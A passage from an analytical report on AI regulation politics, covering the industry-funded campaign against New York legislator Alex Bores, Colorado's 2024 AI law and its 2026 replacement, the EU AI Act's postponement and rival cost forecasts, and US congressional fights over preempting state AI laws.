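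A citation in an agency's reply is also weak evidence that a comment changed the rule. Tran and colleagues report Alexander Love's analysis of 854 federal rules, in which agencies made no change to the binding text in about two-thirds of the cases where they cited a comment. Agencies may acknowledge comments mainly to protect themselves in court.

The researchers overgeneralize when they say that the "AI industry" cites little evidence despite calling for evidence-based policy. Their business category covers companies of every size and sector that commented on AI, so it is weak evidence about frontier developers in particular. The comments also went to federal agencies, whereas the RAISE Act was a bill before a state legislature.

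### The campaign against Alex Bores

Leading the Future is a super PAC, a political committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. It has received more than $140 million from the technology industry, and OpenAI's president is one of its funders. In November 2025, while Hochul was still considering the RAISE Act, the super PAC announced that it would oppose Bores in the Democratic primary for a congressional seat in Manhattan. The district is safely Democratic, so the primary winner was almost certain to win the seat.

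Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics* lists the main outside spending.

| Spender | Aim | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Defeat Bores | More than $8 million |
| Jobs and Democracy PAC, part of the Public First network | Elect Bores | More than $13 million |
| You Can Push Back, funded by the crypto executive Chris Larsen | Elect Bores | $3.3 million |
| DREAM NYC, backed by AI workers and people linked to the AI safety movement | Elect Bores | $2.5 million |
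| Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor | Elect Micah Lasher | At least $10 million |

Employees of AI companies also gave Bores's campaign more than $450,000 directly. Anthropic had given $20 million to Public First Action, the non-profit behind the Public First network, but later said the money could not pay for election advertisements. A restricted donation can still free other money for advertising, which is presumably why Transformer describes the network as indirectly funded by Anthropic.

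Both sides treated the race as unusually important. By October 2026, Leading the Future had spent about $27 million on primaries across the country, 30% of it opposing Bores. The Public First network had spent about $23 million, 56% of it supporting him.

Bores lost the Democratic House primary in NY-12 to Micah Lasher on 23 June 2026 (CBS News, *Assemblyman Micah Lasher wins crowded Democratic House primary in NY-12*, 2026). According to Our Town Downtown's *Bores in Defeat Says A.I is “the Fight of Our Time”*, Lasher received about 39% of the vote and Bores about 34%.

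Lasher was the favourite from the start, so the AI industry's money may not have decided the result. He was a protégé of the retiring congressman, Jerry Nadler, and a former policy director for Hochul, and both endorsed him. The prediction market Kalshi put Bores's chance of winning at 10% when Leading the Future entered the race and at 31% on the day before the vote. An April poll had Bores nine points behind, while polls in May put the gap at four points or less, with some showing him ahead.

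Bores did better after the group began attacking him. The attacks may have helped him by bringing national press coverage and donations from people who resented them. But his allies also spent more than $19 million, much of it late in the race, and by then the other candidates' market odds were already very low. One race isn't enough to separate these effects. Without the attacks, he might have won, or he might have lost by more because few voters would have noticed him.

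The result is also a poor measure of what voters think about AI regulation. Leading the Future attacked Bores for having worked at Palantir, a data-analysis company, and for accepting donations from its employees, although a Palantir co-founder, Joe Lonsdale, is among the group's donors. Voters persuaded by this attack were voting against Bores for reasons other than the RAISE Act. The winner, Lasher, is not an ally of the industry either. He supports a national moratorium on building data centres, and in his victory speech he told the AI companies that "I won’t be taking my cues from either of you".

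Researchers cannot yet estimate the effect of such spending. They would need to compare candidates who were attacked with similar candidates who were not, across many races, and Bores is so far the only candidate that Leading the Future has spent money to defeat.

The group may have cared more about deterring other legislators than about who won this seat. Transformer compares its strategy with that of Fairshake, a cryptocurrency industry super PAC that spent more than $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown in 2024 and made an example of him. Such spending can deter other politicians even if it didn't decide the election, as long as they believe it did. Researchers could look for this effect by comparing how often legislators sponsored AI bills before and after November 2025, and by checking whether those planning to run for higher office became more cautious than the rest.

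No member of the Illinois House voted against SB 315 in 2026, which is slight evidence against a strong deterrent effect. But OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, so members had little reason to expect an expensive campaign against them.

The race does not fit Olson's theory of collective action well, because groups in favour of regulation outspent Leading the Future by more than two to one. Their money came mainly from wealthy donors, people who work in AI and a network linked to a developer, rather than from the general public. The benefits of AI safety may be diffuse, but some people care about it enough to pay everyone else's share. They probably would not do this for dozens of state legislators.

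### When regulation suits the regulated

Like Yandle's bootleggers, the largest developers might welcome a law that hurts their competitors more than it hurts them. If complying cost $8 million a year, that would be 1.6% of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million but only 0.02% for one that takes in $40 billion.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* adds that capture can happen without corruption. Regulators talk regularly with companies that understand the technology better than they do, and gradually come to rely on the companies' judgement. New York's new office could be vulnerable to this because it will deal with only a handful of developers and depend on them for most of its information. It will also depend on their fees for income, but this is less worrying than it sounds because the fees are compulsory, so a developer can't withhold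 them to punish the office.

In the same paper, Dean Ball doubts that technology companies want regulation as a barrier to competitors, and says they have rarely lobbied for it in recent decades. His evidence is thin, mainly an article about how Amazon worked around antitrust law. He was also a fellow at Fathom, which promotes an alternative to a central regulator. But the RAISE Act supports him on this point. The final law exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue, as well as universities doing academic research, so it is poorly suited to keeping out newcomers. OpenAI and Anthropic more likely supported it because it adds little to what California already required.

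Some opponents of these laws had no lobbying budget. In the California debate, academics questioned whether anyone could estimate the risk of an AI disaster, and small companies worried about losing access to the free models they build on. A legislator who dismisses these objections as industry talking points because Meta or Google shared them may miss a real flaw in a bill.

People without money can comment, but they are at a disadvantage in making the kind of argument officials find useful. Tran and colleagues excluded 10,452 comments for being too short, and individuals had written about 80% of them. The researchers cite a survey of 115 former US Environmental Protection Agency officials, in which respondents said they valued comments that contained data and technical recommendations. A large developer can assign staff to write such a comment, but a start-up with ten employees probably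 can't. Because the study counted start-ups and large developers together, this may partly explain why businesses appeared to cite so little.

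## Colorado and the European Union: laws enacted, then postponed or rewritten

In May 2024, Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, signed SB 24-205, the first broad American law on AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or medical care. He asked for changes in his signing letter and negotiated them afterwards, whereas New York's governor settled most of her objections to the RAISE Act before signing it. Colorado legislators postponed SB 24-205 in 2025 and replaced it in 2026, before the state had ever enforced it. Over the same period, the European Union postponed the largest part of its AI Act but kept its rules for the most capable models on schedule.

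### A signature with reservations

The Colorado law applied to "high-risk" systems, meaning those that made, or were a substantial factor in, a decision about someone's education, job, finances, housing, insurance, health care, legal services or essential government services. The companies that developed these systems and the organisations that used them, known as deployers, such as hospitals or banks, had to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, in which a system unlawfully disadvantages people because of a characteristic such as race or sex.

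Researchers had already documented some discrimination of this kind. In *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined software that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. The software predicted patients' costs rather than how ill they were. Because the health system spent less on Black patients who were equally sick, the software underestimated their needs. Correcting the error would have raised the share of Black patients among those selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. The Colorado law therefore targeted a harm that had already been partly observed, and its history is some evidence of whether such observation protects a law from being postponed or rewritten.

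The bill passed the Senate 28 to 7 and the House 41 to 22, according to The Sum & Substance's *“With reservations,” Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill* (2024). Its sponsor, Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez, had worked with a Connecticut senator on identical bills that other states or Congress could copy. As Colorado neared its final votes, Connecticut's governor announced he would veto his state's version, which left Colorado on its own. Polis's administration wanted Rodriguez to settle for a task force, while the attorney general's office testified that the bill contained too few safeguards.

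In his signing letter, Polis warned of a "complex compliance regime" and of a patchwork of state rules that could discourage innovation. He hoped the law would further a national conversation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024). The duties would not begin until February 2026, and he urged companies and legislators to "fine tune" them before then. The late start probably made the bill easier to sign. It also gave opponents, who knew the governor shared many of their concerns, 21 months to lobby for changes.

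### Forecasts of the cost in Colorado

The state's estimate of what it would have to spend under the law changed a great deal. The legislature's nonpartisan analysts, the Colorado Legislative Council Staff, concluded in their *Final Fiscal Note* (2024) that the law required no appropriation. The courts disagreed and asked for $673,957 and 7.6 full-time staff in the first year, mostly for probation services. They had assumed that the law covered any work a computer did without a human, while the analysts read the definition of AI more narrowly.

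By August 2025, the state's budget director estimated that the law would cost $2.5–5 million a year, and Polis said the cost could reach $6 million, according to Taft's *Colorado Gives Businesses Breathing Room Before AI Act Takes Effect*. The courts had doubled their estimate to at least $1.4 million. Representative Brianna Titone, another of the law's sponsors, was baffled and told KOAA that the 2024 analysis had found almost no cost (*Colorado's AI regulations will be under the microscope during special legislative session*). The governor's office replied that analysts don't usually include spending that is two budget years away.

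Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *SB 26-189* (2026) later gave a better explanation. In 2024, most of the state's software for deciding who qualified for benefits followed rules that people had programmed, so the analysts assumed that the law did not apply to it. Software companies then added generative AI to many ordinary products, and the state had to work out which of its systems the law now covered. The analysts' original cost estimate may have been reasonable at the time. The cost of a technology law depends partly on how widely people adopt the technology afterwards, which is hard to forecast.

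Forecasts of the cost to the private sector were far larger. The Common Sense Institute (2025), a research group that promotes free enterprise, published its estimates on 20 August, the day before a special session of the legislature. It modeled the state's economy under several different assumptions.

| Assumption | Jobs lost by 2030 |
|---|---|
| Growth in venture capital investment falls by 17% | 328 |
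| Growth in venture capital investment falls by 39.6% | 764 |
| Growth in the whole technology sector falls by about 40% | 30,359 |
| Employers spend more on human resources | 1,480 |
| Production costs rise by 1% in six industries | About 40,000 |

The Common Sense Institute chose the 1% increase in the last row to illustrate the effect of "even a minimal cost burden", rather than deriving it from the law's duties. It applied the increase to all of finance, housing, health care, education, insurance and legal services. But 1% of everything an industry spends is a lot of money for assessing the software behind some of its decisions, and the group itself wrote that the law left most job-related tasks unaffected.

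The Common Sense Institute reached its estimate of 30,359 lost jobs by misapplying research on the EU's GDPR, which found that the average European venture capital deal raised 39.6% less money after the law took effect. The institute first applied that percentage to Colorado's venture capital, which gave a loss of 764 jobs. It then applied roughly the same percentage to growth in the state's entire technology sector, and the estimate rose fortyfold. The research had measured investment deals, so it gave no reason to expect the same fall in the sector's output.

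Other groups repeated the largest numbers without the assumptions behind them. Jordan Crenshaw, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, said the Common Sense Institute "projects" that the law would cut productivity by 1%, but the 1% was an increase in costs that the institute had assumed. He extended this to the whole country and estimated a loss of up to 713,000 jobs. In June 2026, more than six weeks after Polis signed the replacement, an article on the Colorado Chamber of Commerce website (2026) still cited a possible loss of $5.5 billion and 30,000 jobs.

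Compliance might still have been expensive. The research on the GDPR is evidence that rules on data can reduce investment, and an employer with a small legal department could have struggled to write an impact assessment. But the forecasts that received the most attention were the least connected to what the law required. The Common Sense Institute also mostly left benefits to consumers out of its analysis, so legislators had several estimates of lost jobs but no estimate of how much discrimination the law would prevent.

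### Delay and replacement

An attempt to amend the law failed in the spring of 2025. According to IAPP's *Colorado AI Act faces potential changes in special legislative session*, Polis then asked legislators in the August special session for something "simpler and less expensive to implement". More than 100 companies and organisations hired about 150 lobbyists. Consumer and labour groups backed one bill, business groups backed another, and neither passed. Legislators agreed only to postpone the start date to 30 June 2026.

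Polis then convened a group that included technology companies, hospitals, school districts and consumer advocates to negotiate a replacement. During the negotiations, Elon Musk's company xAI sued the state on 9 April 2026, arguing that an AI model is a protected form of expression (LexisNexis' *Trump Administration’s Challenge to CO’s AI Law & More* (2026)). President Trump had criticised the law in his December 2025 order against state AI laws, and the federal Justice Department joined the case 15 days after xAI sued. The department argued that Colorado violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by making companies prevent unintentional differences in outcomes between groups while exempting some discrimination meant to increase diversity.

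On 27 April, a federal court ordered the attorney general not to enforce the law, or any law amending it, until he had finished writing rules and the court had ruled in xAI's case. The court acted because the legislature was likely to replace the law, according to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026). It did not decide whether xAI was right. Rodriguez introduced the replacement, SB 26-189, four days after the order. The bill passed the Senate 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6, and Polis signed it on 14 May, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026).

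The table compares the two laws. It uses the text of the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) for the replacement, which takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| | 2024 law | 2026 replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Duty of care to prevent algorithmic discrimination | Yes | No, but existing discrimination law applies |
| Deployer's risk-management policy, impact assessments and annual reviews | Required | Not required |
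| Report to the attorney general after discovering discrimination | Within 90 days | Not required |
| Notice to people before a decision | Required | Required, but a prominent public notice is enough |
| Explanation after an unfavourable decision | Required | Required within 30 days |
| Human review of an unfavourable decision | Required | Required where "commercially reasonable" |
| Chance to correct a violation before a lawsuit | No general right | 60 days, until 2030 |

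Colorado's replacement law is stronger in some respects. It covers older scoring software as well as AI, and it voids contracts that would make one company pay for another's discrimination. But it drops the duty of care and the original law's most demanding process duties, whereas California kept many process duties in SB 53.

Those process duties might have uncovered discrimination that individuals can't see. Suppose a lender's software approves 60% of men and 40% of equally qualified women. A woman it rejects can ask for an explanation, correct her data and have a person review her application. But she can't find the 20-point gap, because she can't see the decisions on other applicants. An impact assessment could have found it. As a compromise, a 2026 Connecticut law on employment decisions gives employers a reason to test for bias without requiring them to, by letting a court treat such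 testing as a mitigating factor.

The analysts expected the replacement to cost the state only $56,286, all of it in the first year. That figure covers only spending beyond a budget that they assumed already contained enough money to begin carrying out the 2024 law, so it can't be compared directly with the $2.5–5 million figure.

### Whether documented harm helped

Colorado's legislators dropped the duties they had designed to prevent discrimination, despite evidence that it was occurring. Federal pressure is one possible reason, but Polis had wanted changes from the beginning, and legislators had already postponed the law several months before Trump's order and the lawsuit. The lawsuit may have hastened the law's replacement or made consumer advocates more willing to compromise.

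The number of organisations that had to comply seems more important. SB 53 affects a handful of frontier developers, while the 2024 Colorado law affected employers, banks, landlords, hospitals and parts of the state government. Under Olson's theory, such a large and varied group would probably struggle to organise. But many of its members had already joined trade associations for other reasons, and those associations could take up this issue with little extra effort. Legislators also heard from employers in their own districts.

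The documented harm may explain why legislators replaced the law instead of repealing it. Rodriguez accepted that his first attempt had been "pretty aggressive", according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026). People who could show that a computer had treated them unfairly kept the right to an explanation and, in most cases, a human review.

In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, proposed a policy statement under which federal law might override even Colorado's narrower replacement law. The agency objected that the replacement's liability rules could pressure developers to alter their models' outputs. The Colorado Attorney General's Office (2026) still filed draft rules in August, so companies had to prepare for a law that a federal agency said might not be valid.

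### How general-purpose models entered the AI Act

In April 2021, the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed an AI Act that classified AI systems by their use. It would have banned a few uses, imposed heavy duties on "high-risk" ones such as hiring and credit scoring, and left most others alone. This did not suit general-purpose models, since the same model might write poems for one customer and screen job applicants for another. In June 2023, seven months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the European Parliament voted to add duties for the developers of such models.

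France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules in November 2023, when the negotiations were almost over. Their joint paper proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", with no penalties at first. France and Germany each had a developer to protect, Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha, and both companies had lobbied against binding rules. The three governments argued that the danger lay in how people applied AI rather than in the models, and NetChoice later made a similar argument against SB 1047. Like Newsom's suggestion about "high-risk" settings, this argument does not address the help a terrorist could get from an ordinary chatbot.

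In December 2023, negotiators reached a compromise that divided general-purpose models into two groups. Developers of all such models must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Open-source developers are exempt from the documentation and information duties unless their models pose "systemic risk".

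The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53. Developers must test these models, protect them from theft, assess and reduce the systemic risks, and report serious incidents. The duty to reduce risk is partly substantive, but the Act sets no maximum level of risk.

The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €40 billion in annual revenue, the maximum would be €1.2 billion, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53. The European Parliament approved the final text by 523 votes to 46 in March 2024. The general-purpose duties were to begin in August 2025, and the Commission's power to fine developers and most of the high-risk duties were to follow in August 2026.

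After consulting about 1,000 participants, independent experts wrote a Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, to explain how developers could comply. Its safety chapter, which applies only to models with systemic risk, covers chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. A company that signs it agrees to decide in advance what level of risk it will accept, and not to go ahead with a model that exceeds that level. As with SB 53's safety frameworks, the company chooses the level itself, although the Commission can challenge its choice.

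Signing the code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed all of it, while xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the AI Act. Meta must still comply with the Act, but has to show its compliance another way.

### Rival forecasts of the AI Act's cost

The best-known forecasts of the AI Act's cost date from 2021, before the duties for general-purpose AI existed, and deal with high-risk systems. The *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence in Europe* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021), written for the Commission, estimated the cost of meeting each requirement for a system that cost €170,000 to develop.

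| Requirement | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| Training data | €2,763 |
| Documents and records | €4,390 |
| Information for users | €3,627 |
| Human oversight | €7,764 |
| Robustness and accuracy | €10,733 |
| Total | €29,277 |

The total, about 17% of the development cost, is an upper estimate because it assumes that the company would otherwise have done none of this work. Most companies test their products and keep some records anyway, so the Commission expected an average extra cost of €6,000–7,000, or about 4%. It added €3,000–7,500 for checking that a system complied.

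*How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (Mueller, 2021), published by the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank in Washington and Brussels, was much more alarming. It forecast that the Act would cost €31 billion over five years and reduce AI investment by almost 20%. Laurer, Renda and Yeung replied in *Clarifying the Costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) that the 17% figure applied only to high-risk systems, which the Commission expected to be 5–15% of the total, and only to companies starting from nothing. The Center had in effect applied it to all AI spending.

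A simple calculation separates the two disagreements.

| Share of AI that is high-risk | Extra cost for high-risk AI | Cost per €100 spent on all AI |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 17% | €17.00 |
| 10% | 17% | €1.70 |
| 10% | 4% | €0.40 |

The figure in the first row is more than 40 times the figure in the last, even though both are based on the same study. The number of systems that count as high-risk accounts for a factor of ten, and the amount of work companies would have done anyway accounts for a factor of about four.

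The Commission may have underestimated the share of AI systems that would be high-risk. The appliedAI Institute, a German research organisation, examined 106 business uses of AI in 2023. It classed 18% as high-risk and could not classify another 40%. If companies treated every unclear case as high-risk, 58% of systems would be covered, and the 17% upper estimate would imply about €9.90 per €100. That is still well below the Center for Data Innovation's assumption, but it suggests that unclear definitions could cost companies more than the duties themselves.

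The Center for Data Innovation was on firmer ground about small companies. It calculated that a business with €10 million in revenue could pay up to €400,000 to put a high-risk system on the market, mostly for a quality-management system, which is a set of procedures for controlling how the company designs and tests its products. At a 10% profit margin, this would take 40% of one year's profit. Much of the cost occurs only once, and a company that already had such procedures would pay less. But a large competitor could spread the same expense over many more products. (Forecasters had fought over similar assumptions about REACH, the EU's chemicals law.)

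### Stopping the clock

In July 2025, more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the Commission to "stop the clock" for two years on the high-risk and general-purpose duties. The Commission refused the next day. In September, Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister and author of an influential report on European competitiveness, called for a pause in the high-risk duties. The Commission proposed such a pause in November as part of a "digital omnibus", a package of amendments to several laws.

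The resulting law on AI entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk duties would have begun, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties for uses such as hiring and credit now begin on 2 December 2027. Those for AI in products the EU already regulates, such as medical devices, begin on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

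The Commission had said that the whole digital package would save companies and governments up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. That figure includes savings from changes to data and cybersecurity rules, so it can't be treated as the saving from postponing the AI Act. Both the savings and the costs they would reduce were forecasts.

Postponing a law saves companies less than repealing it. If a company has to spend €100,000 once to prepare a system, delaying that expense for 16 months at 4% interest saves it about €5,100. The only costs the company avoids are the yearly ones it would have had during those 16 months. Meanwhile, job applicants and borrowers go without the law's protection, a loss that the administrative savings do not reflect.

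### Why the general-purpose duties kept their date

The EU postponed the duties that dealt with discrimination in hiring and lending but kept the ones that dealt with the forecast harms of loss of control and AI-assisted biological attacks, even though discrimination was better documented. This is the opposite of what one would expect if evidence of harm protected a law.

Timing is part of the explanation. The companies asked for a pause only a month before the general-purpose duties began, too late to pass a law in time. By November the duties were already in force, and suspending them would have penalised developers that had spent money to comply. But timing doesn't explain why the omnibus left the Commission's power to fine developers in place. That power had not yet taken effect, and legislators could have postponed it along with the high-risk duties.

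The Commission said the delay was needed because companies did not yet have the technical standards to comply with the high-risk duties. European standards bodies had missed their 2025 deadline. The Code of Practice was also more than two months late, but it was ready before the duties it explained took effect. The Commission's explanation is persuasive because a manufacturer can't easily design a product to meet an unfinished standard. Its proposal also allowed the high-risk duties to begin earlier if the standards were ready, which suggests that the missing standards were a real reason for the delay.

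Politicians may also have wanted to protect European businesses. The general-purpose duties fall mainly on a few American companies, while the high-risk duties fall on banks, employers and manufacturers throughout Europe. A similar motive would also fit Colorado, where local hospitals and school districts were among the organisations asking for relief. This explanation fits less well with the Commission's refusal to pause the general-purpose duties when Mistral, a French company with powerful political support, asked it to.

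About a week later, Mistral announced that it would sign the code, which suggests that it found the duties acceptable. The largest developers already tested their models for dangerous capabilities and published safety policies, so the code expanded work they were already doing. A bank that had never assessed its lending software for bias faced a larger change than they did. The EU also gave developers until August 2027 to bring older models into compliance.

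Standards were probably the main factor in Europe, but they don't explain Colorado, where Polis had objected to the duties themselves. In both cases, many local organisations would have had to change how they worked. Growing concern about frontier models is a weaker explanation, because the Commission refused the pause in July 2025, a year before the break-in at Hugging Face. The break-in may have made legislators less willing to reopen the general-purpose duties in 2026, but by then they had little reason to do so.

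In one part of the omnibus, legislators responded to harm that had already occurred. Around the start of 2026, users of xAI's chatbot Grok produced large numbers of sexualised images of real people, and legislators added a ban on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material. The ban applies from 2 December 2026. The victims were easy to identify, and few established businesses depended on making such images. Victims of a biased hiring system are harder to find, and many respectable employers would have to fix it.

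If the standards are ready by December 2027 and the EU postpones the high-risk duties again, the lack of standards was probably not the main reason for the first delay.

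## The United States Congress: from the 2025 moratorium vote to the FRONTIER Act

While states were passing and rewriting AI laws, Congress twice refused to ban them and failed to pass its own rules for frontier models. A major reason for both outcomes was disagreement over federal preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. Technology companies wanted preemption to avoid following different rules in each state. Most Democrats and many Republicans would not give up state laws without strong federal rules in return, and by December 2026 nobody had found a compromise that could pass.

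### Three attempts to stop the states

In May 2025, House Republicans added a ten-year ban on state AI laws to a large tax and spending bill. They chose that bill because a procedure called reconciliation lets the Senate pass budget measures by a simple majority, so the ban would not need Democratic votes. Senate Republicans then tied the ban to federal broadband money. Critics feared that a state with its own AI laws could lose its share of a $42.5 billion programme, according to the Center for American Progress (2025), a think tank that opposes preemption.

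Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, co-sponsored a compromise that would have shortened the ban to five years, then turned against it. She said it could let big technology companies "exploit kids, creators, and conservatives", and that Congress should pass its own protections for children and privacy before blocking state protections. On 1 July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

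Opposition to the ban was weaker than the margin suggests. Only one senator voted to keep it, so nearly all of its earlier supporters must have voted to remove it once they knew they would lose. Ted Cruz, the Republican who had tried to negotiate a compromise, said in September that the proposal would return.

The proposal to preempt state AI laws returned in November, when President Trump asked Congress to put a single national standard in the annual defence bill. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, called the idea "a subsidy to Big Tech", CFO Dive reported, and Senator Josh Hawley also opposed it. The text that negotiators published on 7 December left preemption out, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Lawmakers Unveil Defense Bill Without Spectrum Veto Language, AI Moratorium* (2025).

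Olson's theory suggests that the companies would win these fights, since they were few, rich and well organised. But this time they were asking for a new law, so the obstacles to passing laws that usually protect companies from regulation protected the state laws instead. Governors and state legislators were also organised, and they stood to lose some of their own powers.

Trump then tried to act without Congress. On 11 December 2025 he signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" state laws within 90 days. States with such laws could lose their share of the roughly $21 billion in broadband money left over after states had connected their homes and businesses. The order exempted state laws on child safety, data-centre infrastructure and states' own purchases.

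A president cannot repeal a state law, so the order depended on judges and federal agencies. The National Law Review reported in spring 2026 that the task force existed but the Commerce Department had not finished evaluating state laws.

On 20 March 2026, the White House published a four-page framework that asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The National Law Review expected it to steer legislation towards "demonstrable harms" and away from state rules on how companies develop models. A focus on demonstrable harms would make it hard to justify laws against the worst harms from frontier models, because those harms are still forecasts.

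The administration also opposed state rules that resembled California's SB 53, even when a Republican proposed them. In Utah, Representative Doug Fiefia wrote a bill that would have required large frontier developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. A House committee approved it without dissent, but in February 2026 the White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed", and the bill did not pass. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that Fiefia later beat a sitting Republican senator in a primary by 69.5% to 30.5%. The White House's opposition evidently did not prevent his win, although the result may have had little to do with AI.

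Andy Jung, a lawyer at the think tank TechFreedom, said in May 2026 that "the longer you wait, the harder it gets to do preemption", because states keep passing different laws (Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026)). This resembles Collingridge's argument that technologies become harder to control as they become established. State laws also gain defenders, including the officials who enforce them.

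### The $600 billion estimate

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), whose members include Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google, claimed that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion from 2026 to 2035. It published the estimate in *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* on 28 November 2025, during the fight over the defence bill. Extra tax revenue, one of the estimate's two parts, accounts for $561 billion, or about 94%.

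The other $39 billion would come from cheaper government contracts. The federal government spends about $1.3 trillion a decade on professional services such as consulting and accounting. CCIA's own research found that workers who use AI are 15% more productive. CCIA assumed that preemption would increase adoption by 20%, multiplied the two figures to get a 3% productivity gain, and took 3% of $1.3 trillion.

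CCIA based its tax revenue estimate on a forecast from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, that AI would raise American GDP by 1.5% by 2035, or about $660 billion that year. The federal government collects about 17.3% of GDP in taxes, so it would receive an extra $114 billion in 2035. Adding up the smaller gains in earlier years gives $561 billion.

Penn Wharton was forecasting the effect of AI, but CCIA credited all of it to preemption. CCIA's table compares GDP "with federal preemption" to a baseline that contains none of the AI gain, which assumes that nobody would become more productive by using AI unless Congress overrode state laws. CCIA had already reported that American workers were getting a 15% boost from AI in 2025, a year in which it also counted 131 new state AI laws.

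The table shows how the total changes if preemption is responsible for only part of the growth.

| Share of AI's growth effect due to preemption | Extra tax revenue | Contract savings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (CCIA's assumption) | $561 billion | $39 billion | $600 billion |
| 50% | $281 billion | $39 billion | $320 billion |
| 20% | $112 billion | $39 billion | $151 billion |
| 0% | $0 | $39 billion | $39 billion |

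Halving the effect cuts the total to about $320 billion. The 20% row applies CCIA's own assumption about contractors to the rest of the economy, which would reduce the estimate by three-quarters. Nobody has shown that the 20% figure is right either.

The same economist, Trevor Wagener, had put the saving at up to $269 billion six months earlier, in CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025). In the later estimate, the contract savings fell from $65 billion to $39 billion, while the tax revenue rose from $204 billion to $561 billion. The later method is better in one respect, because it accounts for the extra output that accumulates if AI raises growth every year. But both estimates attribute the whole gain to preemption.

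Crenshaw's article for the US Chamber of Commerce estimated that extending Colorado's 2024 law to the whole country would cost $53.7 billion of GDP by 2030 (Crenshaw), much less than the $272 billion loss that CCIA's table implies for 2030 alone. The two industry forecasts cover different laws, so they needn't agree, but a legislator who received both would learn little about the real cost.

CCIA probably framed its case as a saving to the Treasury because preemption was part of a budget bill when Wagener made the first estimate. He wanted the savings included in official calculations of the bill's fiscal impact. Others kept citing the number after it no longer served that purpose. S&P Global (2025) repeated it in December 2025, and Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) still discussed it a year later, though it noted that the figure rests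 on CCIA's own assumptions. CCIA also left out the possible benefits of state laws, such as preventing fraud or discrimination.

### Competition with China

Supporters of preemption also argue that state laws could make the United States lose its lead over China. Trump wrote in November 2025 that without a single federal standard "China will easily catch us in the AI race". R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter Urging Federal Preemption of Certain AI State Laws and Regulations* warned that a patchwork of state rules threatened national security and economic competitiveness, and that a few states could set standards for the whole country.

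The argument is stronger against some rules than others. If an American developer is only a few months ahead of a Chinese one, a state that could block a release for three months might erase the lead. A requirement to publish a safety plan would not, because a company can write the plan while it trains the model. The laws that California, New York and Illinois have passed are mostly closer to the publication requirement.

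The New York State Senate's *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn’t Cut States off* replies that China has far more national AI regulation than the United States and has caught up anyway. This shows that a country can regulate AI and still advance quickly, but Chinese companies might have advanced even faster without the rules. The article's better point is that people who invoke China rarely estimate how much the regulation would cost.

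The administration's policy on computer chips also weakens its case. In December 2025, the same month Trump signed the order against state laws, his administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Access to advanced chips probably affects China's progress more than a Californian reporting rule does, although one can defend the sales as a way to keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology.

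Losing a race with China is also a predicted harm. A legislator who demands evidence of harm before regulating AI developers should demand equally strong evidence that regulation would put China ahead.

### From a 269-page draft to the FRONTIER Act

The most serious attempt at a bargain came from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican with a graduate degree in artificial intelligence, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. On 4 June 2026, they published a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. For three years, states would lose the power to regulate how companies build AI models, but could still regulate how people use them. In return, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish safety frameworks and submit to an outside audit every six months. The new duties would expire along with the limits on states unless Congress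 renewed them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

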